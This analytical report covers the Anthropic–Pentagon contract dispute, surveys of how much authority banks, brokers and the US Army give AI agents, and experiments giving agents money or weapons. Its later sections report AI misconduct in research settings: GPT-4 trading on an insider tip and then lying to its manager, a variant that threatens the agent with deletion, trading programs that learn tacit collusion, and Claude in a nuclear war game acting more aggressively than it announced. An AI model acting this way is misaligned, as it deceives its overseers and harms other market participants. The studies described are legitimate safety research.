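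The argument that the government should decide how the military uses AI is strong, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. "Mass surveillance" is also vague, and a commander doesn't want to find out halfway through an operation that the supplier interprets it differently.

The evidence that Claude might refuse is weaker. The agency in question, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. A model's refusals also come mostly from its training, so removing two clauses from a contract wouldn't prevent them. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. She concluded that the government's only objection specific to Anthropic was distrust based on the company's public criticism.

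### Anthropic's case

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because, it argued, Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for the job, given the harm a mistake might do. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, quote its warning that such use would endanger American troops as well as civilians. It objected to mass surveillance on the grounds that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law wasn't written to address. Better models could resolve the concern about reliability but would make the concern about surveillance more serious.

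Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. In a January email, he said the restrictions came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he wasn't second-guessing the department's expertise. This answers part of the Pentagon's argument, because a company that trains a model may know about weaknesses its customer hasn't found. But it doesn't explain why the company should have the final say, since the Pentagon could hear the warning, run its own tests and accept the risk.

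Amodei also said Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. This claim is hard to reconcile with the government's evidence that the company said a potential operation would violate its terms.

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had used two laws to designate Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond before acting.

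The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused in April to suspend the second designation. It gave more weight to the military's control over its AI supply during a war than to one company's financial losses. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

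The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Lin held that the first law applies only to a supplier with a bad motive, and that Anthropic had no such motive. The appeals court didn't dispute either point but decided that the second law covers an unreliable product whatever its maker intended. The dissenting judge thought both laws require malicious intent.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full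 court would probably agree to rehear the case. As of early December, no decision had been reported and the second designation remained in force.

Neither court held that Anthropic had to sell Claude without restrictions or that the Pentagon had to accept them. CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* quotes Lin's statement in March that the department could move to other suppliers by lawful means. The courts disagree about how much the government may impose on a supplier that refuses, beyond the loss of a contract.

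### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that he had many other vendors, none of which had raised Anthropic's concerns. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems.

OpenAI nevertheless says its contracts contain much the same restrictions that Anthropic refused to drop. In a July statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it said the Pentagon may not use its technology for mass domestic surveillance or "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The statement also includes a ban on high-stakes automated decisions, which was not on Anthropic's list.

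Whether OpenAI's terms are as strict depends on whether its bans take priority over the "any lawful use" clause that Hegseth required in every contract. The two could conflict because US policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. If the bans take priority, the Pentagon gave OpenAI what it had refused Anthropic, and it objected to Anthropic more than to Anthropic's terms. That would support Lin's finding of retaliation. If the lawful-use clause takes priority, the bans do little more than restate existing law, and the Pentagon got what it wanted. OpenAI's public statement doesn't settle this, and any limits in Google's and xAI's contracts are even less clear.

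### Seven months to replace Claude

The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to stop using Claude. By mid-June it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows to other models, according to Fortune (2026). On 10 September, Michael said about 90% of classified work had moved and that he expected to finish by the end of the month, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The move would then have taken about seven months, one more than planned. Asked in November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, Michael said it didn't for "war activities" or supply-chain work, which doesn't rule out other uses.

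Michael says that the change went well, that military users prefer newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, and that xAI's Grok is faster than both, though he would probably say so whether or not it were true. One unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil rather than the models, because it doesn't let staff build agents or connect the models to their email.

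The dispute is good evidence that the Pentagon values being free to use AI as it chooses. It spent months replacing a model it had already cleared for classified work, partly while fighting a war. But the department might have fought just as hard over the principle even if it had no intention of letting Claude control a weapon. In the short run, its demand probably slowed deployment, since the engineers replacing Claude could have been building something new.

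Michael now says it was a mistake to rely on a single model from any company. If the Pentagon uses several models, the next supplier to refuse will have less bargaining power than Anthropic did.

### A small contract and a large threat

The contract itself gave Anthropic little reason to give in. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $14 billion a year in February 2026, so the $200 million contract was worth about 1.4% of a year's revenue, or about 0.7% when spread over its two years, if the Pentagon spent the full amount. According to Particle News, revenue was running at $47 billion a year by the time Anthropic filed a confidential draft prospectus for a public share sale, which reduces those figures to about 0.4% and 0.2%. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that contracts with all government agencies bring in less than 1% of the company's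 revenue.

The Pentagon was threatening far more than the contract. Google, for example, sells AI to the Pentagon and also supplies computing capacity to Anthropic. Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement would have forced Google to give up one or the other. Anthropic replied the same day that he had no legal authority for such a ban. The official letter was much narrower, covering only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their Pentagon contracts, according to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

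Even the narrower version could be expensive for Anthropic, which told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A loss of $1 billion would be five times the ceiling of the Pentagon contract. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, warns that federal contractors who rely on Anthropic's models still face legal risk and disruption. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's public prospectus warned investors that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

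The government is also a supplier's regulator, not only its customer. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two of Anthropic's newest models, and the company switched the models off for all customers until the government lifted the restrictions later that month. The prospectus mentions this episode along with the Pentagon dispute, though that doesn't mean one caused the other.

Anthropic kept growing despite these threats. Its revenue rate more than tripled within months of the refusal, and it raised about $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Harris and Cho say the government's actions made contractors cautious but also led to a surge in public use of Claude. Nobody knows how fast the company would have grown without the dispute. A small defence company that earned half its revenue from the Pentagon would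 have found it much harder to refuse.

### If every supplier had refused

MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials argued in a court brief that the designation will discourage other developers from setting safeguards. Their fear is reasonable, although OpenAI published its own restrictions four months after the designation. Suppliers may have learned to negotiate limits quietly, or to word them in terms the Pentagon can accept.

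The dispute shows that one company's refusal can change who supplies the state, and that replacing that company can take about seven months when competitors have similar models ready. It doesn't show what the Pentagon would have done if every company had refused. The Pentagon might have accepted the two restrictions, used the Defense Production Act to compel a supplier, or trained its own model. Hegseth threatened compulsion but didn't need to use it because he had other suppliers.

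Officials seem to have been more willing to deal with a company that had refused them when it offered something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Anthropic's Mythos model is unusually good at finding and fixing weaknesses in software. Michael called it "a separate national security moment" in May, and in August Lin noted that the government was still discussing working with Anthropic on it.

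## How much authority AI agents have been given in practice

Surveys and accounts of working systems are better evidence of how much authority AI agents have than the Pentagon's fight for the freedom to use AI in any lawful way. Most of the financial firms that answered the latest British survey use AI agents, but very few expect to let them trade or make payments.

### What British firms told their regulators

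The most detailed figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey on the subject with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies responded, and 105 of them completed the full survey, which included questions about whether they used agents and how much the agents were allowed to do. Of these 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

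| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within rules set in advance | 46% |
| Act alone in some cases but need approval in others | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can have several kinds of agent.

News coverage concentrated on the 2%, which is about two firms, but the 46% whose agents act within fixed rules may matter more. Those agents presumably don't need a person's approval each time, so they have some autonomy, even if the rules let them do very little. Nearly half the firms have therefore let agents act without approval in some narrow area, and almost none have gone much further.

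The authority firms give agents depends on the action. Among the same firms, 16% use agents to communicate with customers automatically, and 34% do or plan to. For executing trades, initiating payments and approving customer outcomes, at most 9% use agents or plan to in the coming year.

The survey counts firms rather than the money involved. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the top ten respondents accounted for 62% of the AI systems that firms rated most important. Two firms with highly autonomous agents would matter much more if they were among those ten. Firms also have a reason to sound careful when answering a regulator. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that the results describe only the firms that took part.

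The 2024 edition of the survey coincidentally also produced a figure of 2%, but for a different measure. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that one in 50 uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions. The 2026 figure is the share of firms with at least one such agent, so the two can't be compared to tell whether autonomy has grown.

The survey's findings on oversight are less reassuring than those on autonomy. Firms widely reported human approval and checks before launch, but only about half reported monitoring their systems afterwards. Such oversight may be enough for an agent that drafts reports for someone to read, but when an agent acts within preset rules, monitoring is the main way to find out that the rules were wrong.

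### Agents in trading

Worldwide figures are lower and harder to interpret. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* cites a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey in which 52% of finance firms were already using agentic AI. But *An eye on AI in financial services*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes the firms in that survey as experimenting and reports that only about 21% had moved beyond the pilot stage. Burges Salmon expects most of the 21% to be fintech companies with regulatory rules and risk limits built into their products.

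In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*). The largest firms seem to fit that description. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, says that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself. "AI" here presumably means newer AI systems, not ordinary trading algorithms.

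Banks' risk departments are one reason for the caution. The Bank of England held three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025, and its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that these departments' wariness may delay deployment. Participants disagreed about whether the departments were too careful. Several thought firms would have to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits, because agents make it harder to keep a human in the loop.

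Breeden agrees that requiring a person to approve every action is "unlikely to be realistic". In November, Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, compared AI agents to human agents, who have always been able to pursue different aims from the people they work for. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall also thinks autonomous trading agents could collude and make markets more volatile. The survey evidence suggests that most firms haven't yet given AI agents the authority these warnings concern.

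Firms can also take access away. Goldman Sachs had encouraged bankers and traders to build their own applications with AI coding tools, but by November it had restricted the tools largely to engineers and quantitative specialists, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build*. Its reasons were productivity and risk management. The same article cites a survey of chief financial officers at firms using or piloting agents, in which 43% said they would grant moderate access with human approval and none said they would grant full access.

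### More agents, but not more firms reporting profits

*The state of AI in 2026*, a report for the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), draws on a survey of 1,719 people from many industries, conducted between May and June. Among respondents from organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%.

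The share of respondents who attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI was 37%, about the same as in 2025. If companies expanded their use of agents only after seeing profits, this share should probably have risen as well. They seem more likely to be acting on expected profits or fear of falling behind. However, the profit question covered all kinds of AI and organisations of every size, so losses elsewhere could hide gains at the companies scaling agents.

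A company can scale an agent without giving it much authority. A bank that gave 10,000 employees an agent that asks permission before every step would still count as scaling it. The survey is more informative about compute budgets. About 20% of respondents said that running costs, including tokens, had limited their use of AI.

### What usage records add

Records of agents' actions avoid some of the problems with asking executives. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls (individual requests by an agent to do something, such as run code or send a message) and used Claude to classify them. About 73% appeared to involve a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

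These percentages count actions rather than agents, so a coding agent that edits files 500 times has 500 times the weight of an agent that makes one large payment. Software engineering made up nearly half the calls and finance no more than a few percent, so the study provides little evidence about banks. The study could overstate how autonomous agents are, because customers may review their work in systems that Anthropic can't see.

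One group of calls involved agents trading cryptocurrency for profit. Claude rated these calls an average of 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk. Anthropic doesn't know whether the trades were real. If they were simulated or very small, the low risk score makes sense, and the calls are not evidence about agents that control large sums.

In the study, new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions of experience, this rose to more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving actions beforehand to monitoring the agent and intervening when necessary.

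Some of the change may arise because people who distrust an agent are less likely to reach their 750th session. Even so, the pattern is a reason to expect autonomy to increase without any new decision by management, because users who have approved hundreds of harmless actions may get tired of being asked.

### Customers who let agents trade

Some individual investors have given AI agents more authority than the large banks have. Several brokers, including Robinhood and Webull, now let customers connect agents such as Claude or OpenAI's Codex to their accounts, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Hindustan Times. The agent can then buy and sell without the customer approving each trade. Robinhood keeps the agent's portfolio in a separate account and notifies the customer of every trade, so the customer is on the loop.

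Dean Ahrens, a 19-year-old investor, has a Codex agent that searches options data for large, aggressive trades, probably by institutions. It scores each trade and checks it against a list of criteria. If the trade passes, the agent buys to try to profit from the momentum. Ahrens said his account had grown from $3,000 to $8,000 in a few months. Colin Edsman, a hairstylist and stay-at-home father, runs several Claude agents from his laptop and said they were outperforming most of the accounts he manages himself.

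Both men reported their own results, and the period was too short to separate skill from luck. People whose agents lost everything might also not want to talk to a reporter. The article also cites a working paper in which AI models, asked to design an investment strategy, recommended concentrated portfolios and expensive, much-publicised stocks. These portfolios didn't appear to do better than following the market. If that holds for trading agents too, customers are granting them authority for returns they expect but may not get.

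Moomoo, another broker, opened to AI agents in April. Its US chief executive, Neil McDonald, estimates that they could execute about 20% of its trading volume by the end of 2026. He is predicting the success of his own product, and that volume could come from a much smaller share of customers. An agent that makes 100 trades a day adds about as much volume as 2,000 customers who each make one trade of the same size per month.

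A broker typically earns more when its customers trade more, while the customers bear the losses, so it has a good reason to give AI agents access to their accounts. A bank can have the opposite incentive. The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026) reports that outside agents can read some customers' balances through data-sharing services, but JPMorgan doesn't let them send money or pay bills.

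Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, cited risks to the bank and its clients, including large numbers of rogue agents. These are real risks, but refusing also protects the bank's profits. Investors had worried in September that agents would move customers' money out of low-interest accounts, which are a cheap source of funding for banks. Delegation may therefore bring high returns to a customer but lose money for the bank that has to allow it. Meanwhile, JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a user's cash flow and moves money to earn more interest.

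### Two funds that keep a person

Poesis, a new investment firm in California, has given agents more of the investment process than most firms have. The Insider, relaying a Bloomberg report, says that agents in the firm's first fund, AI Clarity, choose the shares and decide when to buy and sell them. They can also bet against a share index to protect the fund when they see signs of a downturn. Co-founder Alex Popa and his team set the limits and approve the trades. The founders have been investing their own money since August and plan to admit outside clients early next year.

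The fund holds shares in 80 to 100 companies and expects to keep each holding for about three years. Replacing a third of them every year would take about 60 purchases and sales, or slightly more than one a week. Approving that many trades takes little time, and an hour's delay hardly matters for shares held for years. Poesis's decision to require human approval is therefore weak evidence that it distrusts its agents.

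Poesis has also let teams of AI agents run two strategies for a week with no human involvement. One was long-term investing in the style of Warren Buffett, and the other was a faster strategy meant to be insensitive to the overall market. Both stayed within their mandates. This is mildly encouraging for the faster strategy, but a long-term investor may do almost nothing in a week. The fund lost 0.3% in October, when the S&P 500 lost almost 1%, but one month is too short a record to show much.

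Bracket22, an investment firm owned by Brian Kelly, used to employ seven or eight people in New York, Hong Kong and California to follow markets around the clock. According to Exame, which relays a CNBC report, staff and infrastructure cost an estimated $5 million a year, and the AI agents that replaced them cost $30,000 to $40,000 in cloud computing. One agent manages the research, another tests quantitative models, a third reads price charts and a fourth tries to refute the others. Kelly still makes the final decision on every investment.

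By Kelly's own figures, that is a saving of more than 99%. The figures seem to leave out the time he spent building and supervising the system, and they don't measure whether the research is as good as before. But they help to explain why he still makes the final decision. Delegating research already gives him nearly all the possible savings. Letting the agents invest without him would save only some of his own time, and it would expose all the firm's money to their mistakes.

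Bracket22's agents have taken over the work of an entire research team using little compute. Its yearly compute bill would cover less than ten minutes of Jane Street's reported contract with Crusoe.

### Agents on the Army's network

US Army Cyber Command is giving agents more authority in stages. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, initially about a dozen soldiers and civilians, to build agents for jobs such as data engineering. By October the task force had mapped out a whole Cyber Protection Team of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

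The agents first work in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes can't reach real systems, and later on the Army's part of the Defense Department's network. People check an agent's work and retrain it before it moves on to the next task, but they aren't necessarily involved in every action within a task.

Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, treats each agent like a new human operator and allows it to do only a few things. He said the plan is to write guardrails based on what people have learned from operating, defending and attacking networks, then "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". The Singapore Consensus recommended a similar approach, giving agents more freedom as they prove reliable, but Eubank didn't say what an agent must do to qualify. He also said that so far no agent had strayed, but agents under tight restrictions have had few chances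 to do so, and the claim comes from the officer responsible for them.

Project Griffin, a separate Army pilot, is meant to respond to intruders faster than human analysts can. Its agents would read data from the Army's network sensors and take defensive action automatically. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the agents would respond together with a human operator at first, "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously", according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026).

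The Army asked for several controls:

- *Confidence thresholds* let administrators decide how sure the system must be before it takes a given kind of action. They might let it block a suspicious file at 80% but require 99% before it disconnects a server.
- *A master kill switch* stops pending autonomous actions of the more serious kinds within seconds.
- *An undo function* reverses commands that the agents have already triggered.
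- *An audit trail* records every action.

The kill switch can stop only actions that haven't happened yet, so the undo function complements it by reversing commands that have already run. But it can't reverse the effects those commands have had, such as a unit losing access to its maps for an hour.

Army officials also worried that the agents themselves would give attackers a new way in. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, said that many vulnerable agents would leave the network worse off than before. An intruder who takes over an agent gets its permissions, so giving an agent more authority makes it a more valuable target even if it never makes a mistake.

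The other was the cost of tokens. A defensive agent has to read network data all day, whether or not anyone attacks. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, reading 10 billion tokens a day would cost $3.65 million a year. That is more than the combined $2.6 million for the whole pilot, for which the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, according to ExecutiveGov. The Army could save money by filtering the data with cheaper software and running the agents only on suspicious activity, but the agents would miss anything the filter missed.

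Lexington and Griffin are also the programmes that officials chose to discuss in public. The Army asked for minimal human oversight of ECHOTRIBBLE, the mainly offensive agent, and if a working version exists, its permissions are probably classified. The public record may therefore make military agents look more closely supervised than they are.

### Returns, reversibility and delay

How much authority people give AI agents seems to depend more on the gain from removing the last person than on the total gain from using AI. Goldman Sachs earns far more from trading than a 19-year-old with a few thousand dollars, but only the 19-year-old lets an agent trade unsupervised. Removing the last person would gain very little at Poesis and Bracket22, where a person makes a few unhurried decisions. The gain is very large in a race between market makers, and firms automated those races long ago. Network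 defence is between these cases, so defenders will probably drop human approvals sooner than long-term investors will.

How much authority agents get also depends on whether their actions can be undone. Firms readily use agents to write code, which someone can correct before it runs, and the Army wants an undo function before it lets agents act on their own. But reversibility doesn't explain everything. Ahrens can't undo a bad options trade, and British firms are more willing to automate customer emails than trades, even though Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action.

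The size of the loss and who bears it explain these cases better. A badly worded email usually does little harm, and Ahrens is risking his own money. A bank that makes a wrong payment may have to compensate the customer and answer to a regulator. This fits the model of a firm deciding alone, which also implies that the firm will be less careful about losses that fall on others. Irene Aldridge, a former quantitative trader, told the Journal that agents reading the same public data could crowd into similar positions and make markets more volatile. No single customer has much reason to prevent that crowding.

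It's harder to tell whether firms are withholding authority permanently or are just slow to grant it. Eubank's plan, Poesis's week without people and the habits of experienced Claude Code users all suggest that people give a system more autonomy as they get used to it. Goldman's restrictions on coding tools are evidence against this. The British regulators have repeated their survey every two years, so a 2028 edition with the same questions about agents would show whether more firms had started letting them trade.

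## Experiments with agents given money, weapons, compute or internet access

Most large financial firms don't let AI agents trade without approval, but researchers have let agents do this, usually with simulated money. They have also put language models in command of imaginary countries with nuclear weapons, paid for agents to work on a problem far longer than usual, and connected them to the live internet. Experiments like these could show whether giving agents more authority and resources raises risk, but few compare agents given a lot with agents given a little.

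### Trading programs that stopped competing

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several trading programs learn by trial and error. In each round, each program is given the true value of an asset that expires when the round ends. Other traders buy and sell at random, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the total of all orders. A large buy order from one program therefore raises the price for that program and its competitors.

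Suppose, with invented numbers, that two programs have information that an asset is worth 12 cents more than its current price, and that each unit either one buys raises the price by 1 cent. If one program buys *x* units and the other buys *y*, the first earns (12 − *x* − *y*) × *x* cents.

| | A buys | B buys | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 18 | 18 |
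| Only B holds back | 4.5 | 3 | 20.25 | 13.5 |

When both buy 4 units, neither can earn more by changing its order, so competition should lead to this outcome. Both would earn more if each bought only 3, but then either one could earn still more by raising its own order to 4.5. Dou and colleagues found that their programs nonetheless limited their orders, and earned more than competitive profits, across a wide range of simulated markets. The programs didn't communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

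The programs use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). Each one keeps a table that gives every possible order size a score in every situation. A situation consists of the last round's price, the last round's true value and the current true value. After each trade, the program updates one score:

> new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit just made + ρ × best score in the next situation)

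A high α makes old results lose weight quickly, and a high ρ gives future profits more weight. The program usually places the order with the highest score but sometimes tries a random one. These random trials become rarer as training goes on.

The programs learned to punish each other in markets with little random trading and many investors who traded on price alone, without following news about the asset's value. Early in training, large orders appeared most profitable because the other programs were still acting at random. Once every program placed large orders, those orders earned less. Occasional trials then showed that small orders earned more as long as the last price had moved only moderately, a sign that the other programs were also placing small orders. After a big price move, all the programs returned to large orders. In the example, a program that places a large order while the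 others place small ones gains 2.25 cents once, then loses 2 cents in each following round of competition, so two rounds of punishment outweigh the gain.

When random trading is heavy, a big price move is no longer evidence that a program has stopped cooperating, so punishment stops working. The programs still placed small orders in many of these markets because they had learned to be too cautious. Suppose a program places a large buy order while the random traders are also buying. The price jumps, the program loses a lot, and its score for large orders collapses. It then stops placing them, so it never gets the results that would correct the score. If the program is lucky instead, it overrates large orders, keeps placing them and soon corrects the error. Pessimistic mistakes therefore last longer than optimistic ones. The programs all profit from this excess caution because they all share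 it.

The more the simulated programs earned by colluding, the less accurate prices became and the harder it was for others to trade without moving prices. Both kinds of collusion were stronger when fewer programs competed. However, a regulator who reduced random trading would weaken collusion through excessive caution but strengthen collusion through punishment.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that Dou and colleagues themselves rule out any agreement or intent. His objection to the word is fair, especially for the over-cautious programs, which aren't responding to one another. But the traders on the other side still lose money. The absence of agreement or intent is also one reason the behaviour would be hard to police, since competition authorities look for communication or shared intent.

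A more serious doubt is whether real firms' programs would behave like this. A Q-learning program starts with no knowledge of markets, and it can't read a rival's research or investigate why it stopped placing large orders. A trading firm's employees could notice that larger orders would make money and change the program. The simulation also keeps the number of competitors fixed during each experiment, but high profits in a real market would attract new ones. Dou and colleagues were revising the paper for the *American Economic Review* in July 2025, so other economists were still reviewing it.

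*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that markets can work well even when individual traders are foolish, provided that their mistakes are independent and cancel out. Agents that run the same language model may all make the same mistake.

If collusion of this kind arose, the firms involved would have little reason to stop it. Most failures of a trading agent lose its owner money, but collusion raises the owner's profits at other traders' expense. Requiring human approval for each order might not help much, because the individual trades would be small and look prudent.

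### The insider-trading test

In 2023 Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, would break the law while trading in a simulation. GPT-4 managed a portfolio for an imaginary firm that was under pressure to perform. It received a tip about a coming merger after being told that management disapproved of insider trading. Although nobody had told it to use the tip or to lie, GPT-4 often made the trade, then falsely told its manager that the decision was based on ordinary market analysis.

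The agent's lie about the trade matters as much as the trade itself, because a firm that keeps a human on the loop often relies on the agent's own account of what it did. An independent record of the messages the agent received before each trade would have exposed the lie.

*When Agents Collude* (2026) reuses the scenario with five kinds of pressure. In one version, missing the profit target may lead to layoffs and the agent's own deletion. In another, regulators are watching closely and will probably catch an illegal trade. In a third, the agent rejects the tip in writing before it faces the same decision. The experiment separately records whether the agent makes the trade, lies in its report, and keeps lying under questioning. These separate results are more useful than a single pass or fail because a firm could respond to each problem differently. For example, if agents obey the law only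 when they expect regulators to catch them, the firm needs better monitoring more than a better code of conduct.

The 2023 result is weak evidence of how often today's models would trade on a tip. They have had much more training in following rules, but many have probably also been trained on descriptions of this test, so a model could pass it and still deceive people in a situation it didn't recognise. More recent evidence that agents deceive people without being told to comes from computer security tests in which agents had access to real people rather than simulated managers.

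### Alpha Arena

In October 2025 the research firm Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money for its Alpha Arena contest and let them trade for 17 days without human input, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. The models traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies, including Bitcoin and Dogecoin (techntrek, 2025). These contracts follow a coin's price and do not expire, and traders usually buy them with borrowed money, which enlarges both gains and losses.

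ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances.

| Model | Final balance | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Jiemian reports that GPT-5 lost more than 62%, which doesn't match this balance. According to ForkLog's figures, the six models together lost $17,702, or about 30% of their money.

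This doesn't show that Qwen was a good trader. If each model had an even chance of making or losing money, and their results were independent, at least two of the six would end up ahead 89% of the time. The results weren't independent, since all six models traded the same coins over the same 17 days. A model that happened to bet in the right direction early, with enough borrowed money, could have won without any skill.

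A trading contest would have to run for a very long time to show whether a model's profits came from skill or luck. Suppose a model is skilled enough to earn 2% a month on average, which would be excellent, but its monthly results typically vary by 20 percentage points around that average. Ruling out luck with the usual 95% confidence would take about 400 months, or 33 years. Running many copies at once wouldn't help much, because they would all face the same market. Testing the model on old prices would be quicker, but it may have learned from its training data what happened next.

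A different model won Nof1's next season. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025) reports that Grok 4.20 gained an average of 12% and made money in all four of the season's competitions, with GPT-5.1 second. Earlier versions of both models had finished in the bottom two places in the first season. The new versions may have been better, and four profitable competitions are stronger evidence than one. But the season lasted only about two weeks, so the same market movements could have helped Grok in all four.

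The contest showed that current agents can run a trading account for weeks without supervision, and several lost about half of theirs. No model had to ask for approval, so the contest didn't test whether human approval would have prevented those losses. A person checking the trades might have refused the worst bets, or might have approved them and lost just as much.

### Simulated nuclear crises

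Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several earlier language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts in war games. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026) argues in *AI Arms and Influence* that studies like these mostly used one-off decisions or simple payoffs, which left players little room to build a reputation or learn about an opponent.

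In Payne's simulation, two AI models play rival leaders with nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves, over 329 turns in total. Each turn, both models assess the situation, predict the other's move, announce what they intend to do and choose an action, which may differ from what they announced. Neither sees the other's choice until both have chosen. The options range from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

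| Model | Nuclear alerts or threats | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages show the share of games in which each model reached or passed a given level of escalation. Both sides made nuclear threats or raised their alert level in 95% of games, but they didn't necessarily use the weapons. All-out nuclear war was rare. The percentages in the last column represent one case for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2.

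In both cases, GPT-5.2 chose an extreme action short of all-out war, and a simulated accident turned it into all-out war. Payne had included a small chance that the simulation would replace a model's action with a more violent one, to represent a technical failure or an officer acting without permission. The simulation told only the affected model that the change was an accident. Since Payne set the chance of an accident, the 14% can't be used to estimate how often a real system would start a nuclear war. The two cases do illustrate why escalation is dangerous even for a player that intends to stop in time.

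The models' options included eight ways to give ground, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, but no model ever used one, even when it was losing. Claude's deception would also be hard for an opponent to handle, because it did what it had announced 84% of the time when little was at stake, then usually acted more aggressively than announced once the crisis turned nuclear.

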